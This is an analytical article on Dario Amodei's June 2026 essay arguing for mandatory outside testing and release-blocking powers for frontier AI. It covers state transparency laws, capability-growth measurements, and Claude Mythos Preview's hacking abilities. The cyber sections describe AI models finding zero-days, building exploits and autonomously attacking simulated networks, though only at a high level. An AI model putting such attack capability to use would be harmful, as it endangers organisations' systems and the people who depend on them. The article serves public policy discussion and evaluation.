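# Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" and its proposals for binding AI regulation

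## The essay of 10 June 2026 and its background

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* on his personal website on 10 June 2026. In it, he argues that the US government should require outside testing of the most powerful AI models and be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous one. Anthropic published two companion documents the same day: the Advanced AI Framework, on safety rules for AI developers, and the Economic Policy Framework, on job losses. The company also pledged $350 million for economic research and a fellowship programme.

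Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and moved into machine learning at Baidu and then Google Brain. He rose to vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before leaving in 2020. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela, now its president, and other former OpenAI staff.

Anthropic sells access to Claude, a family of large language models. These AI systems learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some customers pay for a subscription, and others pay by the token, which is a fragment of a word. For its newest model in June, Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens sent by the customer and $50 per million written by the model. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, and that its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled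 up to a full year) had passed $47 billion.

On 1 June, nine days before the essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Amodei was therefore asking for regulation of his own industry while his company prepared to list. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, predicted at once that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic completed the sale in November and raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company had raised in a first offering, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

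The June essay builds on two earlier ones. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), Amodei speculated about how far AI could improve human welfare, especially in medicine. "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) was about the dangers: AI systems that develop goals of their own, biological weapons within reach of people without training, and governments that use AI for surveillance and repression. In the June essay, Amodei cites the January one in three footnotes, mostly takes its account of the risks as given, and focuses on what governments should do.

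### What Anthropic published

Amodei divides the essay into five policy areas. On regulation and public safety, he wants outside experts to test models above a certain size for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and the government to have the power to block models that fail. On the economy, he proposes better statistics on job losses, incentives for employers to keep staff and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term tax-funded income support. On scientific innovation, he asks drug regulators to prepare for a large number of AI-designed medicines and to decide now when AI analysis may replace slower experiments. On civil liberties, he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. On geopolitics, he calls for a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips among its members and denies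 them to adversaries.

Only the first two areas have a companion document. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) has one part on the duties of developers and another on measures that would help society withstand a biological or cyber attack. Amodei calls it a "legislative proposal", which overstates how finished it was. The framework consists of recommendations in ordinary prose, leaves open which government body would enforce them, and gives several options on the hardest question, how the state would block a model. Anthropic circulated the text of a bill only later.

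The Economic Policy Framework covers three scenarios, with unemployment at about 5%, about 10%, and unprecedented levels. The $350 million is for this half of the package. Amodei writes that Anthropic will give "substantial financial backing" to both proposals, but the sums on Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* page, which shares the essay's title, go to an economic policy research fund and early-career fellowships, and none goes to model testing.

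### The model released the day before

The essay appeared about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. Many accounts wrongly place the essay one day after the model's release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) dates the announcement to 7 April and reports the company's decision not to offer the model to the general public. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software, could use it. The programme had roughly 50 members at first, and on 2 June Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations.

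Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Its launch announcement gives that date only in an editing note, but Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) and Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) both reported the launch that day. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could switch to Claude Mythos 5, another new release.

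Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When a Fable 5 user asks about hacking, or about most subjects in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for Mythos 5. The company calls all these models "Mythos-class", and the phrase appeared in headlines on 9 June, which is probably why people confused the two releases.

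Amodei's main evidence that AI had become dangerous was Mythos Preview, and by June he had two months of experience with it. The day before the essay appeared, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. The company had tested the model's safeguards and brought in outside testers, but it decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough, and no US law required it to get anyone's approval first. The essay asks Congress to stop leaving this decision to companies.

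On 4 June, six days before the essay, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and so speed up further progress. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the report arguably more important than the company's dispute with the government, which soon drew heavy press coverage. Amodei cites the report in a footnote to his essay.

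Sources disagree on the essay's date. Axios reported it on Wednesday, 10 June, while Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) gives the date as 11 June, perhaps because it was already Thursday in Shanghai. According to the Fudan account, the US Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June that made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

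### Compute, scaling laws and the "country of geniuses"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers have tended to use training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's computers perform while training the model. Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, while ten thousand such chips working together would take less than twelve days.

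Compute matters because of the scaling laws, a subject on which Amodei led a research team at OpenAI. Researchers who trained language models of many sizes found that a model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls in a regular way as compute rises. Over a wide range the relation is roughly

error ∝ C^(−α)

where C is the training compute and α is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the error by about the same fraction. If companies also multiply their compute by a steady factor every year, the error shrinks by a steady fraction every year, and the improvement is exponential in time.

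Amodei makes the bolder claim that the scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. The researchers measured prediction error, and no fixed formula converts a given drop in error into skill at programming or biology. Evidence for the link between lower error and such skills has to come from the models' track record, which is strong. Amodei points out that in four years they went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

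If the trend lasts another year or two, Amodei expects "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means AI that does most intellectual work far better than people and runs as a great many copies at once. In the essay's last part, he imagines 100 million of these geniuses serving one state, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture and ten million to weapons research, among other tasks. The essay is urgent because of this forecast, since Congress can take several years to pass a law.

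### The rules in force on 10 June

The American laws on frontier AI at the time were transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and incidents but do not let the state stop a model. Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass three of them, in California, New York and Illinois. Only California's was in force on the day he published the essay.

| Law | Position on 10 June 2026 | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
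|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, with effect from 1 January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Awaiting the governor's signature | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's framework, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic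 risks and a report with each new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version, which is close to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators replaced a test based on compute with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also gave a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier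 AI Models*, 2026). Davis Polk (2026) summarises the law's duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk documents and reporting safety incidents. These duties start in 2027, so Anthropic was premature in writing, on its summary page for the framework, that New York law "already" required safety frameworks and system cards (public reports on a model's capabilities and risks).

Amodei also dates the passage of Illinois's SB 315 too early, to "early 2026". The state's House of Representatives approved the bill only on 27 May, by a unanimous vote, as Varona (2026) reported in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*. The legislature sent it to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). He signed it on 6 July, nearly four weeks after the essay, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts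 AI Safety Law* (2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July. The Illinois act copies much from the other two and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, but an unfavourable finding does not take a model off the market.

The penalties in all three states are small relative to the revenue of the companies they apply to. At the revenue it reported in May, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes.

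Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test frontier models or disclose the results. The debate in Washington was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the California law stood. Another order, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a larger role in examining new models but let developers decline. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step. Axios judged that his own proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

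## Amodei's argument that disclosure rules are no longer enough

Anthropic spent much of 2025 lobbying for transparency laws. In June 2026, before two of the three state laws it had backed were in force, its chief executive wrote that such laws were not enough. Amodei presents this as the second stage of a plan and not as a change of mind. His reasoning is spread over the essay's introduction and first part, and comes to six steps:

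1. AI capabilities grow exponentially.
2. Legislation takes years, above all in Congress.
3. Detailed safety rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most serious risks, because nobody knew what form those risks would take.
4. Disclosure was therefore the right policy at the time, since it would produce the evidence for better rules later.
5. The risks are now visible.
6. Binding rules are therefore due.

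Amodei's claims about how fast AI and Congress move are empirical, as is his claim that the risks are visible, although his wording on the risks is more cautious than his tone. He treats Claude Mythos Preview as proof of the cyber risk, but writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Nobody can check directly what a 2024 statute would have missed. Judging whether disclosure was right, and whether binding rules are due now, means deciding how much danger to accept and how far to trust a regulator.

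Amodei gives no figures to show that legislation is slow, and the record is mixed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the act's requirements take effect only in January 2027. In 2026, an Illinois bill went from a House vote to the governor's signature in less than six weeks. The executive branch can move even faster, as the Commerce Department did when it issued its order against Anthropic's models two days after the essay. His claim that legislation is slow is best supported for Congress, which had passed no frontier AI law.

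Amodei also gives two different reasons for having settled for disclosure. In the first part of the essay, he calls it the right approach given how little anyone knew, but in the introduction he says it was "all that was possible" because policymakers saw AI as one more consumer technology. If politics was the obstacle, the lack of knowledge matters less to his argument, and stricter rules might have been worth having all along. The political obstacle was also smaller in 2023 than he suggests. OpenAI was then openly calling for the licensing of powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

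### Hayek and Collingridge

One argument against early rules builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim in the 1940s that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central authority can gather it in time to use it. Amodei applies this to rule-making, arguing that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules are often both burdensome and ineffective. In AI, a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, but an outside regulator still lacks it.

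David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the Collingridge dilemma in 1980. Society can cheaply change the course of a new technology but cannot yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

Amodei uses only half of this dilemma. He held back in 2024 because too little was known, but the difficulty of acting late is an argument against having waited. By June 2026 many businesses depended on Anthropic's models, so blocking a release would disrupt far more than it would have two years earlier. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Transparency laws fit that advice fairly well, and Amodei comes close to it when he says they "preserve optionality."

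Hayek's point does not weaken with time in the same way. Two more years of AI development exposed a risk, but the knowledge is still inside the companies. If regulators knew too little to write good rules in 2024, they have much the same problem now, and the models are more complicated. Amodei proposes having outside evaluators examine the models directly. Hayek's usual remedy of leaving the matter to the market works badly here because the price of an AI subscription does not include the cost of a catastrophe to people who never subscribed.

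### The Responsible Scaling Policy and SB 1047

Amodei's evidence that early rules misfire comes from his own company. Since 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In a footnote, Amodei writes that when Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of requirements for future models, a very likely outcome is that requirements of little importance take up 95% of its compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He adds that Anthropic has observed this "multiple times". Anthropic could at least rewrite its own policy, but a statute is much harder to change.

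The 95% figure looks like an illustration rather than a measurement. Amodei does not name any requirement that wasted effort or any danger that the list missed, so readers cannot tell how bad the problem was. He also runs a company that such rules would bind. Still, the example has some force because Anthropic wrote those rules with full knowledge of its own models and no hostile lobbyists to appease, advantages a legislature would not have had.

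The same footnote cites two public letters about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. The bill would have gone well beyond disclosure by placing obligations on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, and by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The later state bills dropped this "kill switch", which CSIS notes was among SB 1047's most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

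Amodei writes that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, and the letters from 2024 support this. In July Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. Its main objection was to letting the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred. It preferred to make a company liable if a poor safety plan led to a catastrophe. Legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, but he was not certain and did not endorse it. His 2026 proposal would have the state intervene before harm occurs, a power Anthropic had wanted to narrow two years earlier.

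After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which came out in June 2025. The report also put transparency at the centre, so Amodei was not alone in thinking it suited the period. But disclosure had little time to do the job he assigns to it, because California's law had been in force for just over five months when he declared the disclosure stage over.

### How fast capabilities have grown

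The best-known measurements of AI's pace come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its central measure, the time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and related each model's success rate to the length of the task. In simplified form the curve is

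P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Progress then sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was roughly an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. If Congress needs two years to pass a law, the horizon would grow about elevenfold in that time at the older pace and about a hundredfold at the newer one.

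The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. In January, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

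Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures capability in equal units, so nobody can say whether capability itself grows exponentially. That is a fair objection to Amodei's phrase about "general cognitive capabilities", but it does less to weaken his case for urgency, which requires only that models will soon do dangerous things they cannot do today.

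A larger gap in the evidence is that METR can score only some kinds of work. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update included some of this harder-to-verify work. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

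Ordinary office work may be even further from the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use within their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the projections from a separate capability index, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But so large a gap is hard to attribute to the conversion alone, and it is a reason for caution about equating "27 hours" with more than three days of an employee's work.

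In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, to measure how far progress outran expectations. Superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

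Most of these misses concern mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Cautious forecasts about the wider economy held up, and Todd sees no large effect yet on GDP or employment. Some forecasts of AI capabilities were also accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

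*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates the risk of overcorrecting a forecast. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to her original guess, though it had changed the tasks in between.

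The measurements support Amodei's premise about the speed of AI progress best for software. Hacking is software work with a checkable result, whether the attack gets into the system, so the measured pace bears most directly on hacking, the one danger he treats as proven. It is much weaker evidence of how soon a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

### Objections and replies

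It is not obvious that anybody can write good rules now if nobody could in 2024. In January 2026, five months before he called for binding regulation, Amodei was still warning that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology moves quickly. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) quotes this warning with approval. By Amodei's own account, only the cyber risk has become clearly defined since then. A legislature would still have to write rules for the other three risks in his proposal without fully understanding them.

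His best reply is that requiring testing assumes less than requiring specific safeguards, because testers can change what they look for. An episode from November supports him. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had seen this evidence, but the public, which depends on disclosure, had not. Even to the evaluators, much of it had several plausible readings, and a regulator would have to decide whether to block a model on similar evidence.

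People more worried about AI make the opposite complaint, that waiting for visible harm leaves too little time to respond. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the same assessment found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to bring their predictions forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. If they are right and Congress takes several years to pass a law, as it usually does, one begun in June 2026 will come too late.

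Amodei partly concedes this. He calls the first government actions "at least a year out of step" with the technology, and he warns in a footnote that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have the advantage and the worst case is worse. His defence is that lawmakers act when they can see a danger, and the veto of SB 1047 suggests that California, at least, would not have acted sooner. That explains the delay but does not make it safe, and Amodei himself later called for development to slow down.

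Even a well-targeted law may soon be out of date. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, complains that many bills treat AI as a static, uniform technology and define it in ways that may not fit the next models. He recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a duty to collect data on whether the law works. Sunset clauses suit a technology that changes every few months, but they also give companies a reason to wait for the law to expire, and they rely on Congress to act on time, which Amodei assumes it cannot do.

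The alternative is a short statute that leaves the technical standards to an agency. It would last longer but give officials more discretion, and Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He would therefore limit the power to block models to four named risks. If the next serious danger is not one of those four, the law will have the same defect he found in Anthropic's own list.

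## Claude Mythos Preview as evidence for regulation

Amodei bases his statement that "the risks are clearly here" mainly on one AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. He writes that it showed that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity", and that it "proves beyond doubt" the strategic importance of AI to individual countries and the world. He also warns of biological risks and risks from autonomous AI. Test results and records of real attacks can show whether the cyber risk is real. Strategic importance depends partly on how governments behave, and the warning about biology and autonomy is a forecast.

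### The model and its restricted release

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), says the company did not explicitly train the model for this. The skill came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work alone.

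An attacker needs a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and an exploit (working code that takes advantage of the flaw). Earlier Claude models found vulnerabilities but could rarely exploit them. One comparison tested models on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had since fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this ability as one of the main reasons for not putting the model on general sale.

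Anthropic instead tried to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

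The restriction on models of this class was brief. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, it put Fable 5 on general sale behind new safeguards. Fable 5's underlying model is at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, the version without the cyber restrictions, succeeded 36.7% of the time on a test of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

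### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to a program's developers. They put a program on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model to find a flaw in it. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the flaw was real and important. Zero-days make a good test because the model cannot have memorised them during training.

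Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

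The claim of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. When Anthropic announced the model, human reviewers had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. By late May, outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. If the same share holds for all 6,202 flaws that the model rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 deserved it, which supports the claim. Anthropic's partners reported another ten thousand or more serious flaws in their own software.

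Developers have fixed few of the open-source flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. It had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers and knew of 629 fixes. VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted only 202 about five months into the project. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. An attacker with a similar model could exploit any unfixed flaw, which supports Amodei's warning. That risk also gives Anthropic a reason to keep the details secret, which makes the warning harder to check.

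Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, objects to this secrecy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He calls the project a "fantastic PR move", finds the data "fishy" and complains that Anthropic is asking the public to trust it. Anthropic partly answers this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details against it later. The fingerprint proves that Anthropic had the finding by a certain date, but outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw is until the details come out.

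### Independent tests

The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025.

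AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it and averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later received a newer version of the model and published stronger results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

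| Results published in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
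| December | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The two ranges in the spring tests were easier than most real targets. No security staff were watching the network, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but that its performance against well-defended ones was still unknown.

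Zero Energy, the range used in the December tests, partly answers that. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), a typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168. The range still had no active defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks, but warned against concluding that they could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

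The size of Mythos Preview's lead over other models is less certain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published the day after Amodei's essay, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. It put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, maintains that recent models follow long-term trends, with no sudden jump. But its example is a general programming benchmark, and the ability to build exploits could have jumped even if programming ability stayed on trend.

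Epoch AI's estimate is also less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Much of the jump comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one of them and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth, AISI's ranges, had no such connection and also showed a large improvement.

The evidence that Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws is weaker still. Serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers. Schneier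 says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. His claim goes further than the evidence supports, but he is right that the press treated the model's superiority as settled.

Anthropic had obvious commercial reasons to cite its own product as proof of danger, since a reputation for extraordinary power attracts customers and investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares. But its commercial interest lies in people believing that its model is uniquely powerful, and outside tests give little support to that belief. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. Amodei's case for regulation does not depend on Anthropic's model being the only dangerous one. A rival with similar abilities strengthens it, because Anthropic's decision to hold back its own model does not bind anyone else. Where outsiders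 still have to rely on the company's claims, as with the unfixed flaws, their distrust is a reason to want the compulsory outside testing he proposes.

### Attacks since June

For months after the essay, the expected wave of attacks did not come. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing an unusually large number of flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if attackers were using AI to do more of what they already did, but were not yet exploiting the newly discovered flaws on a large scale.

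The NCSC's details fit that reading. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers running software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October. The attackers worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Their activity was easy to detect, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

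This is evidence that AI already helps attackers, but not that criminals have the abilities Mythos Preview showed in tests. It is also less reassuring than it first sounds, because good practice protects only the organisations that follow it, and AI makes it easier to find those that do not.

The attacks also show a limit of Amodei's remedy, because no government can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. In AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and the more recent estimate is 4 to 6 months. The NCSC therefore expects the abilities used to solve Zero Energy to reach open models during 2027. A power to block releases could at best give defenders more time unless it also covered open models, including foreign ones.

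How much that time is worth depends on whether AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Delaying a dangerous release has real value if any advantage for attackers is temporary, but only postpones the damage if that advantage lasts. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the end. Earlier automated tools for finding flaws also worried security experts, and they are now a standard part of defence. But Carlini and colleagues warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is gloomier. He argued in September that attackers benefit more for now, because automated defences are not mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

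### Strategic importance

Amodei's claim about "global and national strategic consequence" is easiest to defend as a description of how governments behave. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. China's top intelligence official and the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, also expressed concern. Two days after the essay appeared, the US government used export controls, which it does not apply to ordinary software, against Anthropic's newest models.

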